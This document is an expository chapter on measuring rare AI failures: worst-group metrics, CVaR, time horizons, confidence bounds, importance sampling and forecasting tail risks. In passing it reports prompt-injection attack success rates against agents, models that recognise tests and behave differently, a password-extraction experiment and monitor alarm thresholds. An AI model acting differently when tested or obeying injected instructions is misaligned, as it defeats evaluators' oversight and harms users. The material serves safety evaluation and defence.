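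Once the groups are known, the simplest summary is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, though an evaluator can use recall instead. Worst-group accuracy is a better basis for comparing groups than AUPRC, which tends to favour groups with more positives. Developers can also train a network to minimise its error on the worst group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) names GroupDRO as the standard method for this, but notes that such methods generally assume the groups are already known.

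Worst-group scores can mislead if they replace the average completely. Suppose 900 pedestrians belong to one group and 100 to another. System A finds 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, and system B finds 71% of both. B has the higher worst-group recall, but it misses 290 people while A misses 75. In the small group, B finds only one more person than A. An evaluator needs the result and size of every group, not only the lowest result.

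A poor result in a subgroup isn't always dangerous. On the limb X-rays, the AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients, because worn joints are seldom an urgent finding. Evaluators therefore have to judge which errors would be harmful before they look for the lowest score.

Developers of language models rarely publish such breakdowns. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare facts, languages and cultures, reports that worst-group accuracy often differs sharply from average accuracy, but that industry leaderboards seldom show it. Safety research may not be much better. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), four of ten papers on AI alignment reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one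 person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

### Spending the test budget on risky slices

An average can be broken down by slice only if the test contains enough cases from each slice. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing these cases, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. The paper tests it on 1,000 street images from a car's front camera, with a limit of 200 images to examine closely.

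1. Name the risky conditions in advance. A language model suggested a list, and Hüger reviewed and shortened it to six slices.
2. Give each slice a weight. The weight rises with the severity of a miss, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is to detect people in it, and how likely users are to trust the system too much. Pedestrians near vehicles, who may be partly hidden, got 0.23, night 0.19, and small or distant pedestrians 0.15.
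3. Tag the images with cheap signals, such as low brightness for night or a short box around a person for a distant pedestrian.
4. Add up the weights of each image's slices and select the 200 images with the highest totals.
5. Report the results together with a warning about any slice that has too few images.

Hüger compared the risk-based selection with a random sample and with a simple set of hand-written rules. The main measure was the share of selected images that belong to a risky slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. It was 34.0% for the random sample, 35.0% for the rules and 98.5% for the risk-based selection.

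Much of that gain comes from how a discovery is defined. Only images inside the risky slices can count, and 634 of the 1,000 images were outside all of them, so a random sample could reach at most about 37% on average. It reached 34.0%, which suggests that roughly nine in ten images inside the slices contained a miss and that picking 200 of those images at random would have done almost as well as ranking them. The detector was also very weak, with a recall of 4.5% on the random sample. With a better detector, misses would be rarer and the ranking might matter more.

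Hüger says the 98.5% isn't an unbiased estimate of general performance. The procedure selects images that are likely to contain failures, and the measure counts only failures in the slices he chose. Recall was higher on the risky images (12.7%) than on the random ones. He attributes this to the risky set having more pedestrians and more images in which the detector found somebody. Reweighting the results can't correct the bias, because images with low totals had no chance of selection. Estimating the overall miss rate requires a separate random sample.

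The tags are another weakness, because those for small, crowded and partly hidden pedestrians came from the detector's own output. An image in which it detected nobody couldn't get one of these tags. Selection also can't make up for images missing from the collection, where only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night and three as glare. The procedure is most useful here because it requires the evaluator to report that the test provides almost no evidence about either condition.

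### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

When some errors do more harm than others, an evaluator can examine the largest losses without defining any groups. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs of an AI agent cause no loss and the other ten cause a loss of 100 each. The mean loss is 1, the same as if every run had caused a trivial loss of 1.

A quantile is a cut-off in the sorted costs. The 99% quantile is the smallest cost that at least 99% of the runs don't exceed. In this example it is 0, because exactly 990 runs had a cost of 0. Like the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, it can discard the cases that matter.

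Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases beyond such a cut-off:

CVaR of the worst 1% = average cost of the worst 1% of runs = 100

CVaR depends heavily on the size of the tail. The worst 5% of runs contains the ten costly runs and 40 harmless ones, so its average cost is only 20. Because CVaR is an average, it doesn't distinguish ten runs that cost 100 each from a single run that costs 1,000. If a cost of 1,000 means that somebody has died, the evaluator should report the maximum too. Worst-case IoU similarly averages the lowest scores.

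Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a measure related to CVaR to protect agents that work in many steps. Before each step, their system samples several possible outcomes and estimates the cost of each. It then averages the highest costs, giving more weight to the largest. With equal weights, this would be CVaR. If the average exceeds what remains of the whole task's cost budget, the system rejects the step and tries another.

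One experiment replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average to test whether the tail matters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models. The attackers put malicious instructions either in the user's prompt or in data the agent reads.

| Version | Attacks in the prompt | Attacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Defence with an ordinary average | 78.9% | 46.8% |
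| Defence with the tail measure | 45.2% | 29.7% |

With the average, the defence was hardly better than none. However, the average of a set of costs is never higher than the average of its tail, so the same budget is a looser limit when applied to the average. A lower budget might have recovered some of the difference. The success rates are also plain averages over attacks, so they don't show how much damage was done by the attacks that still succeeded. Pan and colleagues plot the costs in the tail, but they calculate them with the same scorer that the defence uses to block steps.

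Any tail measure needs enough samples to include outcomes from the tail. If a step has a 1% chance of a disastrous outcome, ten samples will miss it 90% of the time, and even CVaR calculated from those samples will then show no danger.

### Success half the time or four times in five

Evaluators can also look beyond an average by requiring more reliability. METR reports an 80% time horizon for AI models as well as a 50% one. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. The horizons are the task lengths at which that predicted chance is 50% and 80%.

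In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five on the same tasks. The exact factor is unknown because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

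Even 80% is far too low for work in which one failure could injure someone. The fitted curve has the form

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^b

At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. With horizons of 16 hours and 3.1 hours, b is about 0.84, and the same curve would reach 99% at a task length of roughly four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also uncertain for very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The four-minute figure therefore illustrates how steeply the horizon can fall, and isn't an estimate for this model.

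A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which tasks the model always fails may be more useful to an operator than any horizon.

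### The worst of many slices is partly noise

A statistician would object that if an evaluator looks at enough small slices, one of them will look terrible by chance. Suppose a system's true recall is 90% everywhere, and the evaluator divides the test into 50 slices of 20 pedestrians each. The chance that a given slice has five or more misses is 4.3%. If the slices are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does is

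1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵⁰ = 89%

The evaluator will therefore almost certainly find a slice with recall of 75% or less, even though the system has no weak spot. A developer who picks the model whose worst slice has the highest recall would mostly be choosing by chance.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to slice the results more carefully, not to go back to the average. Three precautions address most of the problem.

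**Evaluators should define slices before they see the results.** Otherwise, they can adjust a definition such as "pedestrians at night" until it captures a cluster of errors. If a slice turns up only during a search through the errors, as the chest drains did, the evaluator should test it on new data before drawing conclusions.

Evaluators should set a minimum size for the groups they report. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' software, for example, analyzed only groups with more than 100 cases. But evaluators shouldn't leave a small group out of the results if errors in it would be dangerous. If a test has only two images taken at night, they should report that it doesn't cover night and collect more, as Hüger's procedure requires.

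The simplest way to correct for the number of comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 5% by the number of slices. With 50 slices, a result counts as a proven weak spot only if it had less than a 0.1% chance of arising in a slice with normal recall. In a slice of 20 pedestrians, that takes at least eight misses, or a recall of 60% or less. In a slice of 200, it takes about 35 misses, or a recall of about 82.5%.

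Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared nine overlapping types of hip fracture with the overall result, so this correction would lower the level to 0.05 / 9, or about 0.6%. They report only that the chance was below 1% for the two weakest types, so readers can't tell whether either result meets the corrected level. Only 38 cases were subtle fractures, and the network missed about four of them.

A strict correction also makes real weak spots easier to overlook in safety testing. A slice of 20 pedestrians with a true recall of 70% would usually pass the corrected test. The evaluator should therefore use the correction to decide what to claim, but not what to investigate. Six misses among 20 wheelchair users don't prove that a detector is worse at detecting them, but they are a good reason to film a few hundred more before the car goes on the road.

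## Testing enough to bound a rare error rate

The rarer an error must be for a system to be safe enough, the more test cases an evaluator needs. Testing a detector on a few hundred wheelchair users would be enough to confirm that it misses a third of them. But even if the detector found every one, the test wouldn't show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

### What a test without failures supports

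Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test without failures, the evaluator can rule out failure rates so high that a clean result would have been unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate that remains is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

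upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that zero observed events do not mean zero risk, and emergency-medicine researchers who recommended the rule in 1997.

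| Tests, all without failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A chatbot that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 tests could therefore still give 3,000 harmful answers a day. The real number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

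The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 tests with one failure or 63,000 with two, instead of 30,000 with none.

A rule that allows no failures rejects many good systems. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, and a system must pass 2,995 tests without a failure to show that it meets the limit. A system with half that failure rate would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to five failures in about 10,500 tests gives the same protection against bad systems, but raises the better system's chance of passing to 57%. The extra tests mainly benefit the developer, who is less likely to have a sound system rejected.

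### The 59-case minimum for a false-alarm threshold

The same formula gives the smallest sample with which an operator can certify an alarm threshold. Gao sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless cases, so that none of them triggers an alarm. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of new harmless cases will exceed it, the operator needs m cases such that

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such m is 59, or 29 for a 10% false-alarm limit. One of Gao's settings, an AI agent working in business software, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for either limit. The monitor therefore had no certified threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao points out that its false positive rate of zero followed mechanically from this, and doesn't count it as a success.

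With the minimum of 59 harmless requests, a single unusually high score can push the threshold up so far that the monitor misses most of the harmful ones. With 93, the operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score and keep the same guarantee. Neither sample can be used to estimate recall, which requires a separate sample of harmful requests.

### Common failures and rare ones

A benchmark that is too small to bound a rare failure rate can still be good evidence about a common one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point by comparing how probable a clean result is under two failure rates. With 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from a clean result about whether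 a developer has halved a common failure rate, but almost nothing about whether the developer has halved a rare one.

Kaur, who works at a security company, also calculates that at a failure rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer system. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected and is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur's paper acknowledges. The calculation therefore doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can cancel out a known failure.

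### Dependent tests and unrepresentative conditions

The bound is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 harmful requests and rephrases each one 20 times, which gives 1,000 prompts. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test contains only 50 independent cases. If the model never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 5.8%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

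Published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts per challenge varied from 5 to 30. None of these numbers can simply replace n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, readers can't calculate a bound or tell whether the figure is exactly zero or rounded.

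Even a large number of independent tests cannot bound the error rate in conditions that the tests leave out. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in 30,000 encounters in dry weather, which bounds its miss rate there at 0.01%. If a tenth of all driving is in rain, where the detector misses 1% of people, its overall miss rate is at least 0.1%, or ten times the bound. More tests in dry weather would tighten the bound without revealing the misses in rain.

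Some language models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which can cause a further problem. Kaur notes that all the results may then depend on a single strategy the model adopts once it detects the test. In that case, thousands of prompts could provide little more evidence about the error rate than a few.

### Reweighting and importance sampling

An evaluator who can't afford 30,000 tests can try to learn more from each one. A simple way is to test risky conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of encounters are risky. The evaluator tests 1,000 risky encounters and 1,000 ordinary ones, and finds 20 failures among the risky ones and none among the others. Weighting each result by its real share gives

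estimated failure rate = 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.02%

This estimate is unbiased if the shares are right and the evaluator picked the encounters within each group at random, but it is still very uncertain. Even if the system had no failures in 1,000 ordinary encounters, its failure rate in them could be 0.3%, so the overall rate could be 15 times the estimate.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such probabilities with the help of an altered, unsafe version of the model:

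1. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely.
2. They sample answers from the altered model, and another model judges which ones are harmful.
3. They multiply each harmful answer by a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

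Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in five. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 answers are harmful. If each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate of the original model's rate is (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

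In practice, the weights differ from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the original, for example by letting the original model finish an answer that the altered one began. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually leave that kind out.

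Angell and colleagues showed why testing a single answer per request isn't enough. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Importance sampling produced estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

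In that check, Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so nobody has verified the method's smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one example, the worst rewording raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

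Skilled testers can also provide more evidence per test. Kaur imagines testers who would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If they fail once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the testers succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, their failure provides no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and few testing teams know their own success rates.

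### Forecasting failures that haven't occurred yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict failures in use from a test in which the model may never fail. They start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred, and an ordinary pass/fail test does not distinguish between the two.

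The forecast has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log(share of queries with at least this score) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one in n queries reaches, and convert that score back into a probability.

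The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad family of distributions, the upper tail is close to a line on this scale, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by roughly the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives an exponent of 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, or a probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 60.

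Jones and colleagues use the forecast to estimate two main risks. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

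For the main experiment, a language model wrote many queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues measured 100 to 1,000 of them and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models from before safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

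| | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

72% of the forecasts from the top ten were within one order of magnitude of the true risk. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. It tends to overestimate risk, which is an advantage over the baseline, but a third of the forecasts would still have made a developer think the model was safer than it was.

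To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, although a model can express the same information in many ways. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the tail continues along the same line beyond the tested range and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. The second assumption is doubtful whenever attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts across more than three orders of magnitude, so extending a line from 1,000 queries to billions goes well beyond their evidence.

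Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the assumptions can fail on real prompts. They took messages from real chatbot users that were labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is a type of prompt so rare that the small test set contains none. A forecast based on common prompts can't predict the worst case if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on the rare type.

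Their solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. This training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than 6-fold. In a simulated maze with traps, it reduced the error 14-fold, but ordinary training did equally well.

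An accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum ran the password experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a score. The size of the improvements may not carry over to large commercial models, because the two researchers trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters and designed both main experiments so that the original forecast would fail.

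Schwarzer and Niekum also object that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures. That is acceptable for offensive text in a laboratory, but less so for an AI agent with internet access.

### Choosing which prompts to test again

Extra tests are more efficient when run on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models and collected five answers to each prompt, then another 150 in a separate run.

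For Qwen 2.5 7B, about 7.5% of answers were unsafe in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but not to find all the prompts that could cause a failure.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program on the results of the first run to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Retesting the 10% that it ranked highest found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, whereas retesting a random 10% would find about 10%. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked nearly as well. The method is useful for finding failures, but retesting only 10% of the prompts still missed about three quarters or more of them.

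### Hard cases and the rate in use

Evaluators often fill the whole test with difficult cases. This finds failures quickly and makes it easier to compare models, but the failure rate on such a test differs from the rate in actual use.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of a million messages would therefore contain only about 100 with such signs. OpenAI warned that these are initial estimates and that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot.

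For its new mental-health benchmark, OpenAI instead collected conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers on this benchmark rose from 27.3% in August 2025 to 92.6% in October. OpenAI states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The benchmark conversations are harder than typical ones, so the August result doesn't mean that the model failed 73% of users in a crisis, and multiplying the remaining 7.4% by the 0.01% of messages wouldn't give a valid failure rate per message.

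Even the size of the improvement depends on the cases tested. Failures fell by 90% on the benchmark, but OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in real mental-health conversations. A benchmark built from an old model's weak spots tends to favour the new model, whose weak spots may be elsewhere. To estimate the failure rate in use, the evaluator needs either a random sample of relevant real conversations or a sample of hard cases whose chances of selection are known, so that the results can be reweighted.

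### When the labels are wrong more often than the system

The rarer a failure is, the more accurate the labels have to be. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 10,000 harmful requests, a true miss rate of 0.1%. If annotators also mislabelled 100 harmless requests as harmful and the classifier correctly allows them, the test shows 110 misses, but only 10 are real. A worse classifier that flags those 100 harmless requests would get a better score.

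*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind. Astroware AI, which makes the safety classifier, reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on public benchmarks. The company judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, but that only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabelled. With the corrected labels, the smaller version's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

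Some of the published examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labelled harmful. But Astroware had an interest in the finding, and it judged the prompts by its own safety policy. It also corrected only apparent errors. If annotators often label harmless prompts "harmful", the classifier must have flagged some of those prompts too, and these false alarms were counted as correct. A review limited to apparent errors can only improve the score. A fairer review would have independent experts check a random sample of the apparent successes as well, without telling them how the classifier had answered.

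Automated judges cause the same problem when they label a model's answers. In the retesting experiment, one of the researchers checked 200 answers and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The judge had flagged 0.63% of Gemma's answers as unsafe. Of the prompts that seemed safe after five answers, 3.8% had at least one flag among the next 150. A judge that randomly flagged one in 3,900 safe answers by mistake would produce that many "hidden failures" on its own. The experiment doesn't show how often the judge made this mistake on ordinary answers, so some of Gemma's hidden failures may not be real.

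Judges can also overlook failures. This one caught 76% of the answers that the researcher considered unsafe. If a judge with that recall finds no failures in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.39% instead of 0.30%. Experts don't always agree either. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may depend on who rated them.

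### Writing a pass criterion

A developer who decides after the test what counts as good enough can nearly always find a reason to release the system. The evaluator should therefore write down the pass criterion before the test. A complete criterion has six parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Named error | The car doesn't detect a pedestrian in its path in time to stop |
| Unit | One encounter between the car and one person |
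| Slice | Night, at speeds of up to 50 km/h |
| Operating point | The detection threshold that the car will use on the road |
| Upper confidence bound | 95%, calculated from independent encounters |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 |

The system passes if the upper bound is below the limit. An observed rate below the limit isn't enough, since a system with no failures in ten encounters has an observed rate of zero but an upper bound of 26%.

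The evaluator must also fix the number of encounters in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adding encounters until the bound happens to fall below the limit. Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. If the developer changes the system after a failure, the next test needs new cases, because the change may have fixed only the old ones.

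When there are several dangerous errors, each needs its own bound. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this for software that reads financial documents, where a wrong amount and a wrong currency are separate errors. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the evaluator can divide the remaining 5% among the errors, as in the Bonferroni correction for slices. With ten errors and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, the number of cases the system must pass without failure rises from 2,995 to about 5,300 per error.

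A limit on the error rate can be set in advance and still be too high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for testing AI systems, reports that an automatic evaluator produced no false positives on 20 components. The upper bound on its false positive rate was 13.9%, below the researchers' preset limit of 20%, so they labeled the result "safety confirmed". They state that this doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives. But a 20% limit would be far too high for an error that can injure someone. The limit should be based on how often the system will be used and how much harm the people accountable for it are prepared to accept. If that requires more tests than anyone can run, the developer should publish the bound the test did reach and restrict the system's use accordingly.

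Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the relevant metrics. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Neither article names a metric, sets a maximum error rate or mentions confidence bounds. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes methods for measuring how well machine-learning models classify, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any particular use. Providers are therefore largely free to choose the error, unit and limit.
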